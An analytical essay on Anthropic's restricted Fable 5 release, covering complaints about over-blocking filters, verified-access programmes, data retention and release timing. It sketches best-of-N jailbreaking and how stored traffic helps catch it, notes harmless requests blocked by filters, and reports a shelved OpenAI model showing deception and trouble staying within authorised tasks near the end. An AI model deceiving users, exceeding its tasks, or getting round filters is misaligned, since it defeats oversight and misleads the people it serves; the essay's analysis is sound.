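Complaints about Fable 5 appeared on Reddit within hours of its release. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Mythos Safeguards Stoke Fears of a ‘Permanent Underclass’* quotes one user who called it "completely unusable right now" and hoped Anthropic would relax the filters within a week or two. But many complaints were about cost. A subscriber on a $200 monthly plan reported using about 2% of their allowance every minute. Anthropic also planned to start charging subscribers separately for Fable on 23 June.

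*Fable 5 Is Back, and Developers Are Stress-Testing It* (Harvey, 2026) reports mixed reactions when the model returned in July with an additional cyber classifier. A Reddit user quoted in *False Positives*, an article about the relaunch, said the filters triggered on "far too many tasks". Osmani had collected examples of absurd blocks, but he called the problem a growing pain and kept using Fable.

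Mercor's tests confirm that programmers had lost something after the relaunch, though not how many of them minded or stopped paying.

Usage figures from that summer would be hard to interpret because of the suspension and the stricter filters and limited access that followed. A customer who left in July might have disliked the blocks or the price, or might have stopped trusting Fable to stay available.

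The main results for later versions also don't isolate the effect of the safeguards on user satisfaction. Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.1 slightly above Opus 5 on professional work, but that ranking reflects both the model's ability and any losses from its filters. Anthropic's figures showing fewer blocks in Fable 5.1 and 5.2 don't measure users' opinions. Even ratings of individual answers could mislead, because a user may credit Fable with an answer that Opus wrote.

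Anthropic could learn more from its own records. On 7 August it narrowed Fable 5's biology filter without replacing the model. If biology students then used Fable more, while comparable users in other subjects did not, the narrower filter would be the likely reason.

### Mythos or Opus as the baseline

Critics usually compare Fable with an unrestricted Mythos, and by that standard every blocked request, harmful or harmless, is a loss of capability. thezvi answers that the realistic alternative was Opus for every request.

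A little arithmetic shows how both can be right. Let f be the share of sessions that the filters interrupt, g the extra value of a session with Fable instead of Opus, and c the cost of an interruption, including lost time and annoyance. Assume that an interrupted session loses all of Fable's advantage. On average, per session:

loss compared with Mythos = f × (g + c)

gain compared with Opus = (1 − f) × g − f × c − extra price

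At equal prices, if the filters interrupt 5% of sessions, Opus is the better choice only when the loss from an interruption is more than 19 times Fable's advantage in an uninterrupted session. thezvi's argument is therefore very strong for customers who are rarely interrupted. If the filters interrupt 90% of sessions, Opus is better when the loss is more than a ninth of that advantage. Fable 5 also cost more, so a biologist in June could easily have been better off using Opus all along.

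Opus is therefore the right baseline for someone deciding which product to buy. It is also the right baseline for judging whether the June release helped the public, if Anthropic would otherwise have released nothing. Mythos is the better baseline for working out how much research and software repair society loses because of the restrictions, and whether the protection justifies that loss. A vetted organisation that can choose between the two products also needs the comparison with Mythos.

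Complaints about careless blocking call for comparing Fable with a version whose filters make fewer mistakes. thezvi accepts that Anthropic should improve the filters, but the choice between Fable and Opus doesn't show how good they should be. At launch, the alternative to the crude biology filter was to release Fable later. By August, Anthropic had a better filter, and keeping the old one would have been much harder to defend.

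The Opus comparison has also become less favourable to Fable in one respect. In June, Opus 4.8 was both Fable's fallback and the best Opus model a customer could choose. By November, customers could choose Opus 5.5, but Fable 5.2 still fell back to older models. If Fable blocks a harmless debugging question that Opus 5.5 would have answered, the customer gets a weaker answer than the cheaper product would have given.

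This doesn't apply to every blocked request, because the newer Opus models also have filters. Anthropic says that Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 may also redirect requests for exploits, penetration testing or searches for flaws in binaries to Opus 4.8. Someone who leaves Fable because of its restrictions on those subjects may therefore still be redirected to Opus 4.8.

### Why a visible switch can annoy more

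When Fable is unavailable for a question, the user gets a notice, often in the middle of a job and for no obvious reason. The answer may be identical to the one an Opus user gets, but the Fable user has lost something they expected. People who use Opus all day don't feel this loss because they never see where Fable would have done better.

Zheng and colleagues found that satisfaction depended more on whether an answer matched expectations than on anything else they measured. Participants rated their satisfaction and the match in the same questionnaire, so both ratings may partly reflect a general feeling about the answer. Still, the finding fits the GPT-4o protests, in which people objected to losing a model they had chosen. Pasch suggests that ethical refusals may feel like accusations. A safety notice may feel the same way, and a nurse with an ordinary medical question has reason to resent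 that.

Fable users have more control than the GPT-4o users did, because they can see when the model switches, turn off automatic switching and return to Fable afterwards. This probably reduces the resentment, though having to switch back repeatedly is a nuisance.

Some evidence suggests that users' annoyance is limited to the blocked request. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, seeing refusals did not make people less satisfied with the other answers. But the questions were unrelated to each other and unimportant to the participants, whereas a switch during a long programming job can affect everything that follows. A direct test would give one group Opus throughout and another group Fable with visible switches, then ask both to rate the same Opus answers.

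## Verified access, data retention and delay

A notice and a substitute answer are of little use to a penetration tester whose whole job falls in a blocked subject. Anthropic and OpenAI run verified access programmes for such users, which check who a user is and then loosen some restrictions.

Knowing who is asking helps because the text of a request is often not enough to tell whether it is harmful. In the earlier illustration of base rates, 1 in 10,000 requests was harmful, as was about 1 in 100 blocked requests. If harmful requests were ten times rarer among vetted users, only about 1 in 1,000 requests blocked by the same filter would be harmful, which makes a stronger case for loosening it. But anyone who steals a vetted account also gets its looser filters, which is probably why so many of the entry requirements concern passwords, keys and devices.

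### Anthropic's programme for security work

Anthropic started its Cyber Verification Program in April 2026, at first only for some Opus and Sonnet models. In a September email to one applicant, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), the company said it had adjusted the safeguards on the applicant's accounts to allow the uses described in the application. A security worker blocked by Fable could therefore get a less restricted Opus, but only approved partners had access, through Mythos, to the abilities withheld in Fable.

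That changed on 6 October, four months after Fable's launch. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the programme now includes Mythos and has three tiers. The details below come from Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
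| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

To get Defense Access, an individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its registration details and confirm that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant authentication and stop accepting long-lived keys.

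Red Team Access requires more evidence. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for reporting a software flaw. A smaller firm with neither must have been in business for a year, employ at least two certified testers, and supply a recent contract, report or client reference. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government, and applicants must list the work they can't do in the Red Team tier.

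Some restrictions remain after approval. In all tiers, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also warns that the model and the classifiers may still block work that a tier allows. The biology filters stay on, so someone testing the security of a virology laboratory's software could trigger them.

Anthropic's help page does not include the number of applicants the company has accepted. The best public count is for Project Glasswing, the earlier route to Mythos, which had 150 partners in June according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026).

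### Paperwork after approval

Even after Anthropic approves access, most business products require an administrator to assign it to particular roles or workspaces before anyone can use it. In the Claude Console, where API customers manage their accounts, every administrator counts toward the tier's limit on the number of people. A company with 70 testers and six administrators would have 76 people in a tier that allows 75, and every workspace would lose access until the company removed someone.

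By default, approval also covers only an organisation's own systems. A consultancy that tests its clients' networks needs a separate approval, which takes about a week, for each service it sells. Only its staff may use the model, and clients may see only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. Customers who access Mythos through a cloud provider wait about five more business days.

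An applicant might be approved much faster than this. In AppSec Santa (2026), a security researcher reports being blocked by Claude in the morning and approved by Anthropic the same afternoon. But that was in the programme's early weeks, when it had a single level of access and did not include Mythos, and one quick approval doesn't show how long applicants usually wait.

### Access for biologists

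Biologists waited longer for Mythos. In June, Anthropic expected some biomedical researchers to join an access programme within weeks. By 1 September, it had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Members get Mythos with biology filters set for professional research, while all other filters stay on. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) described the programme as invite-only in early September. By November, Anthropic was inviting life science researchers in general to apply.

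Over the summer, Anthropic told applicants for its rare-disease research grants that projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions. But those grants paid for Opus and other generally available models, so an exemption would not have given a laboratory access to Mythos.

The wait probably harmed many laboratories less than its length suggests, because by September Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5.1 or beat it on several biology tests.

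### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber gives vetted security workers looser filters on its ordinary models, and a smaller group can use the specially trained Cyber models. OpenAI had criticised Anthropic for restricting Mythos, but on 30 April it limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders, according to AppSec Santa.

A customer who moves from Fable to Mythos keeps the same model, so existing prompts and software should mostly behave as before. A customer who moves to GPT-6 Cyber gets a model with different training and may need to test them again.

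OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to select institutions that have service agreements with the company, not to individuals. OpenAI considers each institution's governance, biosafety and security controls before admitting it. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

### Who is left out

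Defense Access is the highest tier Anthropic offers to independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters. It lets them check whether a flaw is real, but penetration testing requires a higher tier that independent testers can't get. A tester who registers a business still won't qualify at first unless the firm has an accreditation or is credited in its own name with finding a flaw. Otherwise, the firm must have been registered for a year and have a second tester.

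Nationality was the larger obstacle for people outside the United States. Fable returned worldwide when the government lifted its export controls on 30 June. However, ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that Mythos 5 was still open only to approved American organisations. The same limit applied to Mythos 5.1 when it launched in September, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit foreign partners as quickly as possible. Defenders abroad protect much of the same software, so they benefit when American partners repair it, but they could not use Mythos on systems that only they run.

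This limit may have eased in October. The help page has no general rule against foreign applicants, and it accepts CHECK, a British accreditation for testing firms, as evidence. But the American government takes part in every decision on Specialized Access, which could make a foreign electricity company reluctant to describe its weak points in an application.

### Two classes of users

The complaint that Fable would create a "permanent underclass" was originally about money. Gizmodo took the phrase from a social media post about Anthropic's plan to charge subscribers separately for Fable. Critics of Project Glasswing similarly argued that vetting would give rich organisations the best models and everyone else weakened ones. Forrester thought the gap between haves and have-nots in security had widened because using Mythos required both approval and a large budget.

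Price has since become a smaller part of the problem. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than Fable 5.1. Subscribers on Anthropic's cheapest paid plan can apply for Defense Access, though they have to buy credits to use Mythos.

The objection about who decides is harder to answer. Forrester points out that Anthropic sets the scope and sensitivity of the filters for security teams around the world without real public governance. The company also decides who is exempt, and can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but the help page mentions no independent appeal.

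Gizmodo suggested that a shortage of computing power mattered at least as much as safety in Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back. A shortage could help explain the narrow release in April, but it does not explain why Mythos stayed restricted after June, because Fable had the same weights, cost the same and was open to everyone.

Anthropic replies that the restrictions are temporary for legitimate users and that access will keep widening. A spokesperson quoted by AIChief said the company intended to offer Mythos-class models without the biology safeguards to the broader life sciences community. In October, Anthropic (2026) also announced free help for defenders who lack resources. One part, OSS Scanner, uses the company's strongest models to regularly check open-source projects that sign up. Another sends engineers and threat research to the operators of power grids, water systems and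 transport networks.

The scanner makes sense for maintainers because it can give them findings from a strong model without giving them a tool that writes attacks. But somebody still has to check each finding and install the fix. Anthropic concedes that Glasswing partners found many flaws but did not reduce the overall risk enough.

### Thirty days of stored data

The access rule that affected the most companies concerned data retention rather than vetting. From 9 June, anyone using Fable or Mythos had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and answers for 30 days. Many businesses had contracts under which Anthropic discarded this data immediately, an arrangement called zero data retention. Forrester warned clients that the rule overrode existing contracts and had no opt-out. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

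The reason for storing data is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries hundreds of small variations on one request until something succeeds. Suppose each variation has a 1% chance of getting past the filters, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 300 gets through is

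1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

or about 95%. A filter that forgets each request sees 300 separate attempts and stops nearly all of them. Someone with the stored traffic can see one person trying 300 times, and can close the account before the attempts succeed.

Anthropic could catch this crude version by counting blocks on each account, without keeping the text. Counting would work less well against an espionage campaign that spreads harmless-looking steps over several days and accounts, because investigators would need the text to see how the steps fit together.

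By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If the automated systems flag one, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. It also promises not to train models on the data.

Forrester noted that the 30-day period matched one in a White House executive order on sharing frontier models with the government, and suggested that safety monitoring and government visibility were now close together. The match is weak evidence for this, because the order concerned early government access to models, not access to customers' conversations.

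### Why businesses objected

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* says that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models under this rule because storing their data would violate privacy frameworks and the GDPR, the European data protection law. That claim is probably too broad, since the GDPR allows companies to store personal data for a lawful purpose.

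Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains the difficulty more convincingly. If a company lets a new supplier store its data, it may have to notify all its customers and revise its contracts. Some material, such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports, has strict rules about who may see it, so review by Anthropic's staff could be a problem even if they kept everything secret. ARC Prize probably refused to test Fable 5 in June for a related reason.

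Data retention requirements also limited verified access. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, an early application form for the cyber programme, excluded organisations with zero data retention. A bank's security team therefore had to choose between its usual privacy terms and looser filters. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says members accept closer surveillance in exchange for models without their filters. By default, Anthropic still requires members to allow data retention, unless they have an exemption for Fable or Mythos.

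### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's solution, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, means a company can store its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic developed it with more than 100 customers. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop weapons or the use of stolen passwords. They send any warning to the customer, whose staff investigate it. Anthropic does not charge for the safeguards, but the cloud provider charges for storage.

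This removes the main legal and contractual objections, but it moves some of the work to the customer. A regulated firm now has to staff the alert queue, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. A large bank already has people for this, but a small medical practice may not.

The system should work well when an honest company has a dishonest employee or a stolen key, because the company wants to know about the misuse. It is less suitable if the company itself is the attacker, because the warnings go to the attacker. Anthropic calls the result "complete privacy", the same as zero data retention. That somewhat overstates the privacy, because the text still exists for a time and automated systems still process it.

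In September, Anthropic promised to introduce the system in phases from the autumn. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable, including Fable 5.2, with no data retention. For those customers, the company does not have the stored records it called necessary in June. It may reasonably consider established businesses a low risk, but stolen business credentials were one of its reasons for keeping the data.

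### Releasing early or waiting

Users also wait longer for a public version. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and released Fable 5, which was about as capable or somewhat more so, nine weeks later. It spent part of that time strengthening the filters. It may also have needed the time to make the model cheaper to run, since the price fell by more than half.

Anthropic then launched Fable without waiting for a precise biology filter, which it said would have taken weeks or months more. The narrower filter arrived on 7 August, 59 days after the launch. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that 4% of sessions concern biology. If Anthropic had held Fable back for those 59 days, or about eight weeks, users would have lost every session they could have had with it. A filter that blocks only the biology sessions would have to stay in place for 200 weeks, nearly four years, to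 block as many (8 ÷ 0.04 = 200).

Biologists would have gained little from the delay except avoiding the interruptions, because they would have used Opus until August either way. The calculation also leaves out harmless requests blocked in other subjects. But the ratio is so large that these losses would have to be very serious to change the answer.

The government's export controls led Anthropic to take Fable offline from 12 June to 1 July, so by 7 August customers had had access for only about 40 of the 59 days since its early release. With more testing before launch, Anthropic might have found the bypass that led to the suspension. But the company expected the stored traffic to help it find false positives, so without a public release the better filter might have taken longer to develop.

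Security is the stronger argument for waiting, because releasing Fable in June gave attackers two more months to look for a way past its filters. In biology, however, the early version may have been safer, because a filter that blocks almost every biology question leaves fewer gaps than one that must distinguish a patient's question from a weapon maker's. Releasing early with broad filters therefore makes most sense when dangerous subjects are a small part of customers' use and the filters can cover them almost completely.

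Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. A broad filter on dangerous subjects would not have solved this problem, and neither would vetting customers, because a model can mislead users just as easily about harmless subjects. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers waited roughly two to six weeks longer than planned for an upgrade.
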